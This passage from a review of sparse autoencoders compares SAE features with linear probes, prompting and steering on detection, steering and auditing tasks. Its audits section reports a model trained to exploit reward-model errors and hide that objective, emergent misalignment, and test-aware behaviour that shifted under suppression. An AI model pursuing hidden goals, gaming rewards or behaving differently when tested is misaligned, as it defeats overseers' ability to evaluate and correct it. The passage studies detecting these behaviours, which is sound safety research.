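Artificial tests of this kind assume that each concept is a direction, which doesn't fit the circle for the days of the week. Costa and Tolooshams cite evidence of a similar cycle for the months of the year. An idealised version of the weekly cycle puts day number $k$ at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

in a two-dimensional plane. Moving two days ahead is then a turn of two-sevenths of a circle, which takes Saturday to Monday as easily as Tuesday to Thursday.

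A sparse autoencoder can represent this circle with seven features, one for each day. Each feature would have an accurate label and could pass tests of specificity and sensitivity. But the labels would leave out the order of the days, which makes the circle useful for calculating dates.

Steering could also move the model to a day that researchers did not intend. Suppose the activations represent Saturday and researchers add an equal amount of the Monday feature without removing Saturday. Because the two directions lie on either side of Sunday, their sum points exactly at Sunday, with about 1.25 times the normal length. Replacing Saturday with Monday would avoid this, but researchers would need to know that the two features belong to the same circle.

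A single feature can be the wrong unit to test, even if the circle representing the days of the week consists of simpler one-dimensional concepts. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe newer methods that search for subspaces or curved surfaces instead of separate directions. Such a method could treat the whole weekly cycle as one object and each day as a position on it.

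## Choosing between a sparse autoencoder and other methods

A feature can pass all these controls and still be the wrong tool, because a simpler method may work as well. Researchers who want to detect insecure code and have a few hundred labelled programs can train a linear probe without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If they want a model to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, they can ask it to in the prompt. Whether an SAE is worth training depends largely on whether researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

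### Detecting a known concept

An SAE calculates its features from the activations, so the features can't contain information that the activations lack. They could still improve a classifier. If a concept has its own feature, the classifier needs one number instead of several thousand, so it should be less likely to pick up an accidental pattern when there are few labelled examples.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They used the activations of Gemma 2 9B on the last token of each text. Ordinary probes used all the activations, while SAE probes used only the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive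 example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

The researchers imitated someone choosing a method in practice. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data, then measured its AUC on test data. If they had tried many dictionaries and reported the best test result, some SAE probes would have won by luck. They made the selection once from five kinds of ordinary classifier and once with SAE probes added. An SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score.

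These tasks had plenty of balanced data, so the researchers also tried harder conditions. They cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, and flipped up to half of the labels at random. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these conditions.

They also did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. A feature for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it doesn't activate on the French phrase. Karne found the same weakness in Serbian.

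### A gain that came from a weak comparison

In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset about biological misuse. Their probes used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the text instead of its strength on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of datasets on which an SAE probe beat the ordinary last-token probe rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

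But the ordinary probe still received only one token. Anthropic's researchers had given their own baseline the highest value of each number in the residual stream, which is a poor summary because a single number there needn't mean anything. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better one:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(v \cdot x_t), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_t}}{\sum_s e^{q \cdot x_s}}.$$

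Here $x_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. Training finds a direction $v$ that detects the concept and a direction $q$ that determines how much each token counts. With this probe among the options, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%.

*takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post by the same researchers, reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline, even though they had wanted SAEs to do better. A weak baseline may also explain part of another disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a study in which classifiers trained on features beat classifiers trained on Gemma's activations, but the activations came only from the last token. The studies also differ in their features and classifiers, so the choice of baseline can't explain the whole disagreement.

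### Harmful requests in disguise

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team chose a task where they expected features to have an advantage. The task was to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). They also included harmless requests that look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous instruction.

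The researchers trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, which included jailbreaks and harmless disguises absent from the training data. They expected an ordinary probe to learn accidental patterns in the training set, and a probe with only a few features to learn the concept itself.

Instead, a linear probe on the activations did better on the unfamiliar examples, with an AUC of about 0.999. No single feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features fit them and also worked on new examples of the same kind, but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the dictionary on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

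Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction lost information. A probe trained on the reconstruction had an AUC 0.002 lower than one trained on the activations on familiar examples and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones, so testing only on familiar examples would have missed nearly all of the loss. An AUC of 0.999 means ranking about one pair in 1,000 the wrong way round, while 0.95 means about one in 20.

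Smith and colleagues reported these results in March 2025 and made fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They say the probing results alone would not have led them to do this. Other groups had also found that SAEs underperformed at probing, steering and removing knowledge from models, and known faults, such as feature absorption and low sensitivity, were accumulating. The few successes mostly involved simple concepts. In one, when labelled examples were scarce, removing features worked better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text). The team still expected SAEs to be useful for investigating puzzling behaviour, and later released Gemma Scope 2.

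Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who worked on one of Anthropic's auditing experiments, disputes what the probing result shows about SAEs. Marks argues that even a perfect dictionary might not help a probe generalise, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly worse result would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggests the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

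Smith and colleagues mention that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model. If so, the features could be accurate and still make a poor detector. Whatever the reason, the linear probe works better for monitoring harmful requests and takes less compute.

### Steering towards a named concept

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared sparse autoencoder features with simpler directions in seven cases of steering Claude 3 Sonnet. They made each simpler direction by subtracting the activations on a few counterexamples from those on a few examples of the concept. The simpler direction steered the model as well as the feature in two cases, and only the feature worked in the other five.

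That test was hard for the simple directions because they came from so few examples. If one text about the Golden Gate Bridge is a cheerful travel guide and the counterexample is a dry news report, their difference also includes cheerfulness and travel, which average out only with more examples. The feature came from an autoencoder that had already been trained on a huge amount of text. The result therefore applies to people who have a trained dictionary and only a handful of examples.

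In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) gave each method more data and also compared features with prompting and fine-tuning. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers across two Gemma 2 models, and a language model wrote 144 training examples per concept. To test steering, they gave the models ordinary instructions while pushing them towards a concept. Another language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently.

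The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but scores of 2, 2 and 0 give 0, so a fluent answer that leaves out the concept gets 0 overall. The table shows averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
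| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting was by far the best way to steer. Difference in means, which is the simple direction from 2024 but with more examples, did somewhat better than SAE features but was still far behind prompting.

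Using labelled examples to choose the feature almost closed the gap in detection but did not improve steering. This agrees with the finding that many features detect a concept without making the model produce it. The detection scores also need some caution, because a classifier that only counts words reached 0.914. The machine-written examples must therefore have contained many words that reveal the concept.

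The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for the SAE features. This helped the SAEs in one respect, because every concept had a supposedly matching feature. But if a label was wrong, the test scored the feature on how well it produced a concept it didn't represent. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs' poor scores partly reflect the automatic labels, which often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

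### What better feature selection recovers

When Arad and colleagues filtered sparse autoencoder features by output score, the remaining features scored close to LoRA at layer 20 of the larger Gemma model (0.546 against 0.602) and above ReFT-r1 at layer 31 (0.470 against 0.401). Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

The filter explains only part of the improvement. At layer 31, Wu and colleagues measured 0.140 for SAE features and Arad and colleagues measured 0.387 before filtering, so about three quarters of the rise at this layer came from other differences between the experiments. Discarding a feature also seems to remove its concept from the average, whereas the other methods' scores cover all the concepts. A filtered score shows how well the remaining features steer, which doesn't help someone whose concept lost its only feature.

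Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead replaced the labels with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted the tag whenever this share exceeded a threshold. They then looked for the best-matching pairs of features and tags.

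Jørgensen and Hansen's matching score strongly penalises false alarms, where a feature activates on a post without the tag. If 1% of posts have a tag, a false alarm counts about ten times as much as missing a post with the tag. They found by trial that this worked well. They explain that users often leave out a tag for something a post mentions only in passing, so some apparent false alarms are correct. A high threshold avoids these doubtful cases by counting only posts in which the feature is active often.

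With these labels, SAE steering came close to LoRA's published score on several forums but remained behind prompting. Prompting improved too, probably because "baseball" is an easier instruction than many Neuronpedia labels. But easier concepts can't fully explain SAE steering's improvement, because it mostly caught up with prompting in how well answers included the concept. Leaving out Arad and colleagues' output score made only a modest difference, so accurate labels may matter more than that filter.

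Jørgensen and Hansen chose the concepts for which they had found good features, so their result shows that an SAE can steer well towards some concepts. A user with a particular concept in mind may not find a good feature for it. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and consider it less useful in products than in research, where it can test whether a feature's label is right.

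Prompts also vary in quality as baselines, and a researcher who tests only a weak one can greatly overestimate what the features add. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment on classifying the sentiment of film reviews, in which researchers amplified a set of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B. This raised the F1 score from 45.3 to 82.5 with the worst of four prompts, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with the best.

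### Making a model answer in another language

Prompting doesn't always win. Gurgurov, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *CLaS-Bench*, asked Llama 3.1 8B the same 70 questions in 32 languages and tried to make it answer in a chosen language, often not the language of the question. If $F$ is the share of answers in the right language and $R$ is their average relevance on a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

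$$S = 100 \times \frac{2FR}{F+R}.$$

A model that always answers relevantly but uses the right language only half the time scores 67.

| Method | Average over 32 languages | English | Chinese | Japanese | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means on activations | 84.5 | 95.9 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 49.8 |
| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 | 98.8 | 96.2 | 83.5 | 52.7 |
| Prompt in English | 67.7 | 7.1 | 60.4 | 48.0 | 83.8 |
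| Difference in means on SAE features | 42.3 | 51.2 | 85.4 | 10.0 | 6.2 |

The plain difference in means did much better here than in *AxBench*. It had more data, with 10 million tokens per language here compared with 144 short examples per concept in *AxBench*. Language is also a property of nearly every token in a text, whereas a concept like baseball comes up only here and there in an answer. Prompting did worst when the target language was English. In one example, the model answered a Russian question in Russian despite being told to respond in English. But prompting worked better than steering for several less common languages, including Swahili, Maltese and Georgian.

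The gap between 84.5 and 42.3 shows that one complete procedure beat another. It doesn't isolate the SAE as the cause, for several reasons:

- The researchers could choose any layer for the plain direction, but open SAEs existed for only five layers. The best settings they report are at layer 20 for the plain direction and layer 25 for the SAE.
- Both methods scale the difference to length one before multiplying it by a chosen strength. The SAE version does this in the space of features and then converts the result back into activations, so the same strength can produce a push of a different size.
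- The public SAEs may have seen too little text in some of the languages. The range from 85.4 for Chinese to 6.2 for Swahili fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it.

Lamsiyah and colleagues rule out damage from a lossy reconstruction, because the procedure restores the reconstruction error after the edit, as clamping does.

The experiment also shifts many features at once, each in proportion to its average difference between languages, so it provides little evidence about how well a single well-chosen feature would work. Gurgurov and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used a single feature to control the output language, with a success rate of up to 90%. A fair test of the SAE itself would compare both methods at the same layer, on the same examples and with pushes of equal length.

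### Removing knowledge and unwanted cues

Clamping or removing the right features is meant to make a model forget a topic and leave the rest of its knowledge intact. Kantamneni and colleagues cite an experiment on dangerous biological knowledge in which fixing the relevant features at chosen values worked less well than existing methods. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that this experiment covered only questions the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options, so the results apply to knowledge the model could reliably produce. For one Gemma model, that was 172 of 1,273 questions. Newer methods use features to decide when to intervene, or to guide a permanent change to the weights, but no matched comparison shows which works best.

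The case for features is stronger when nobody has labelled examples of the concept to remove. Marks gives the example of a classifier that should predict people's professions from their biographies but relies partly on gender. Researchers could retrain it if they had biographies that separate gender from profession. If they don't, they can use a procedure called SHIFT, in which a person reads the labels of the features that the classifier depends on and removes those about gender. The person still has to recognise the unwanted concept.

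Deleting gendered words from the biographies was later found to work well too, which made the demonstration less impressive. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed, but maintains that the argument holds for cues that are harder to delete, which has yet to be shown on a harder task.

### Finding what nobody specified

Probing and steering benchmarks both start from a concept that researchers supply. Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is why SAEs do badly on them. They think SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts, for example when auditors want to know what biases a model's output, or medical researchers want to know what in a patient's record predicts an outcome. Researchers can't train a linear probe for such a problem because they don't yet know which concept to label.

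In one success of this kind, Smith and colleagues found that a feature for question marks was among those that best separated harmful from harmless requests. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about harm. The researchers corrected the data before training their final probes. The SAE therefore helped produce the excellent linear probe, which might have generalised less well without this correction.

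Kantamneni and colleagues similarly found that a feature active mainly on full stops could often be used to distinguish ChatGPT's writing from people's, because the machine-written texts in the dataset more often ended with one. Another feature, for ungrammatical sentences, repeatedly conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, the result differed from the label for a quarter of them. On the mislabelled sentences, the single feature did better than a probe trained on the dataset, presumably because the feature's direction was learned from unlabelled text and so was not affected by the labelling errors.

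But an ordinary probe could find both problems. Running it over a large collection of text showed that it was most active on punctuation, and reading the sentences where it disagreed with the labels revealed the grammar mistakes. The SAE's advantage was mostly convenience, because its features already had labels and example texts. It can also separate several patterns that one probe would combine.

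Sparse autoencoders might also help choose which examples to train on. In *Follow the Features*, Swift and Psounis (2026) ranked features by their average strength and consistency in a large instruction dataset, then selected the 100 examples that expressed the top features most strongly. Of the three selection methods compared, theirs performed best for a Llama model and worst for a Qwen model. The four highest-ranked features were the same for both datasets, so they may describe instruction data in general rather than what is valuable in a particular dataset.

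### Audits of language models

Auditing is closer to what many researchers wanted SAEs for. In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which researchers trained a model to exploit errors in a reward model, the system that scores answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this objective. Three teams found it using a mixture of SAE features, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

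Features let the auditors trace a suspicious answer to the concepts active behind it and then find related texts. But Marks reports that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning without using the audited model's activations, was also a good baseline. An auditor with the training data may therefore not need an SAE, though features could add more for someone who has the model but not its training data and so can't use semantic search.

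In 2025, OpenAI researchers used features to study emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared feature activity before and after fine-tuning and found several features for "misaligned personas", one of which responded to toxic characters. Strengthening this feature produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it reduced them. Behavioural tests had already revealed the misalignment, but the features gave the researchers a candidate explanation to test and a possible warning sign to monitor.

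SAE features have also become part of pre-release audits. In its 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic examined representations connected with recognising an artificial test, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence if the model suspects it is being tested. Suppressing some of these representations made misaligned behaviour more common in certain tests, an effect that researchers could not have found by reading the model's answers alone. However, once researchers know they are looking for test awareness, they can also build a direction from pairs of realistic and artificial prompts, so they need to compare SAE features with such simple directions here, as in any other steering experiment.

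Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the value to overseeing what a model is computing when no data can isolate it. For example, researchers may want to know whether a model is giving the answer it represents as correct or the answer it predicts a person would consider correct. The two agree on almost every question that people can label, so a probe trained on those labels could learn either one. An SAE might provide separate features for them, but the lie-detection experiments are a reason not to trust a feature just because its label looks promising.

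### Describing activations in sentences

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic presented in May 2026, offer another way to discover concepts without labels. They produce a written description of the activations instead of numbered features that someone has to label. One language model turns the activations into text, and another rebuilds the activations from that text alone. If the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, the description must have preserved much of their information.

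A written description needs no separate labelling step, and it can express relations that a list of features leaves out. For example, "The user may be testing whether I will lie" shows how the user, the test and the lie are connected, which separate labels would not. An auditor can also read a description without first choosing which of millions of features to examine.

However, the descriptions can include invented details. Good reconstruction doesn't prevent this, because a false detail can still help rebuild roughly the right activations. For example, a description that mentions Alcatraz might work quite well for rebuilding the activations from a passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, since the model represents the two similarly. Auditors therefore need to check each claim against the prompt, the model's behaviour or an intervention.

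Features are easier to check repeatedly than written descriptions because each feature has one fixed direction. Researchers can measure it on a million texts, steer the model with it and compare it with random directions. They could combine the two methods by using written descriptions to suggest a hypothesis and features or probes to test it.

### Methods for each job

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with a well-tuned linear probe when the target is known. They also recommend including plain activation directions in any attempt to control output. They find an SAE more compelling when researchers can reuse its features across many questions or have no fixed target.

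| Job | Method to try first | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a concept, with labelled examples | Linear probe on the activations | SAE probes did not improve average results on 113 tasks (Kantamneni and colleagues). A linear probe reached an AUC of about 0.999 on unfamiliar harmful requests (Smith and colleagues). |
| Make a model write about a concept | Prompting | Prompting scored 0.894 and SAE features 0.165 (Wu and colleagues). Better labels brought some features close to LoRA (Jørgensen and Hansen). |
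| Make a model answer in a common language | Difference in means | It scored 84.5, compared with 67.7 for prompting and 42.3 for the SAE version (Gurgurov and colleagues). |
| Remove a cue that no labelled data isolates | SAE features, compared with deleting words | Features worked on biographies, but so did deleting gendered words (Marks). |
| Find an unexpected pattern in a dataset | SAE features or a probe's strongest examples | Both revealed accidental punctuation cues and labelling errors (Kantamneni and colleagues). |
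| Find a model's hidden objective | SAE features, behavioural tests and training-data search | Three of four teams succeeded in Anthropic's auditing game. Semantic search was a good baseline (Marks). |
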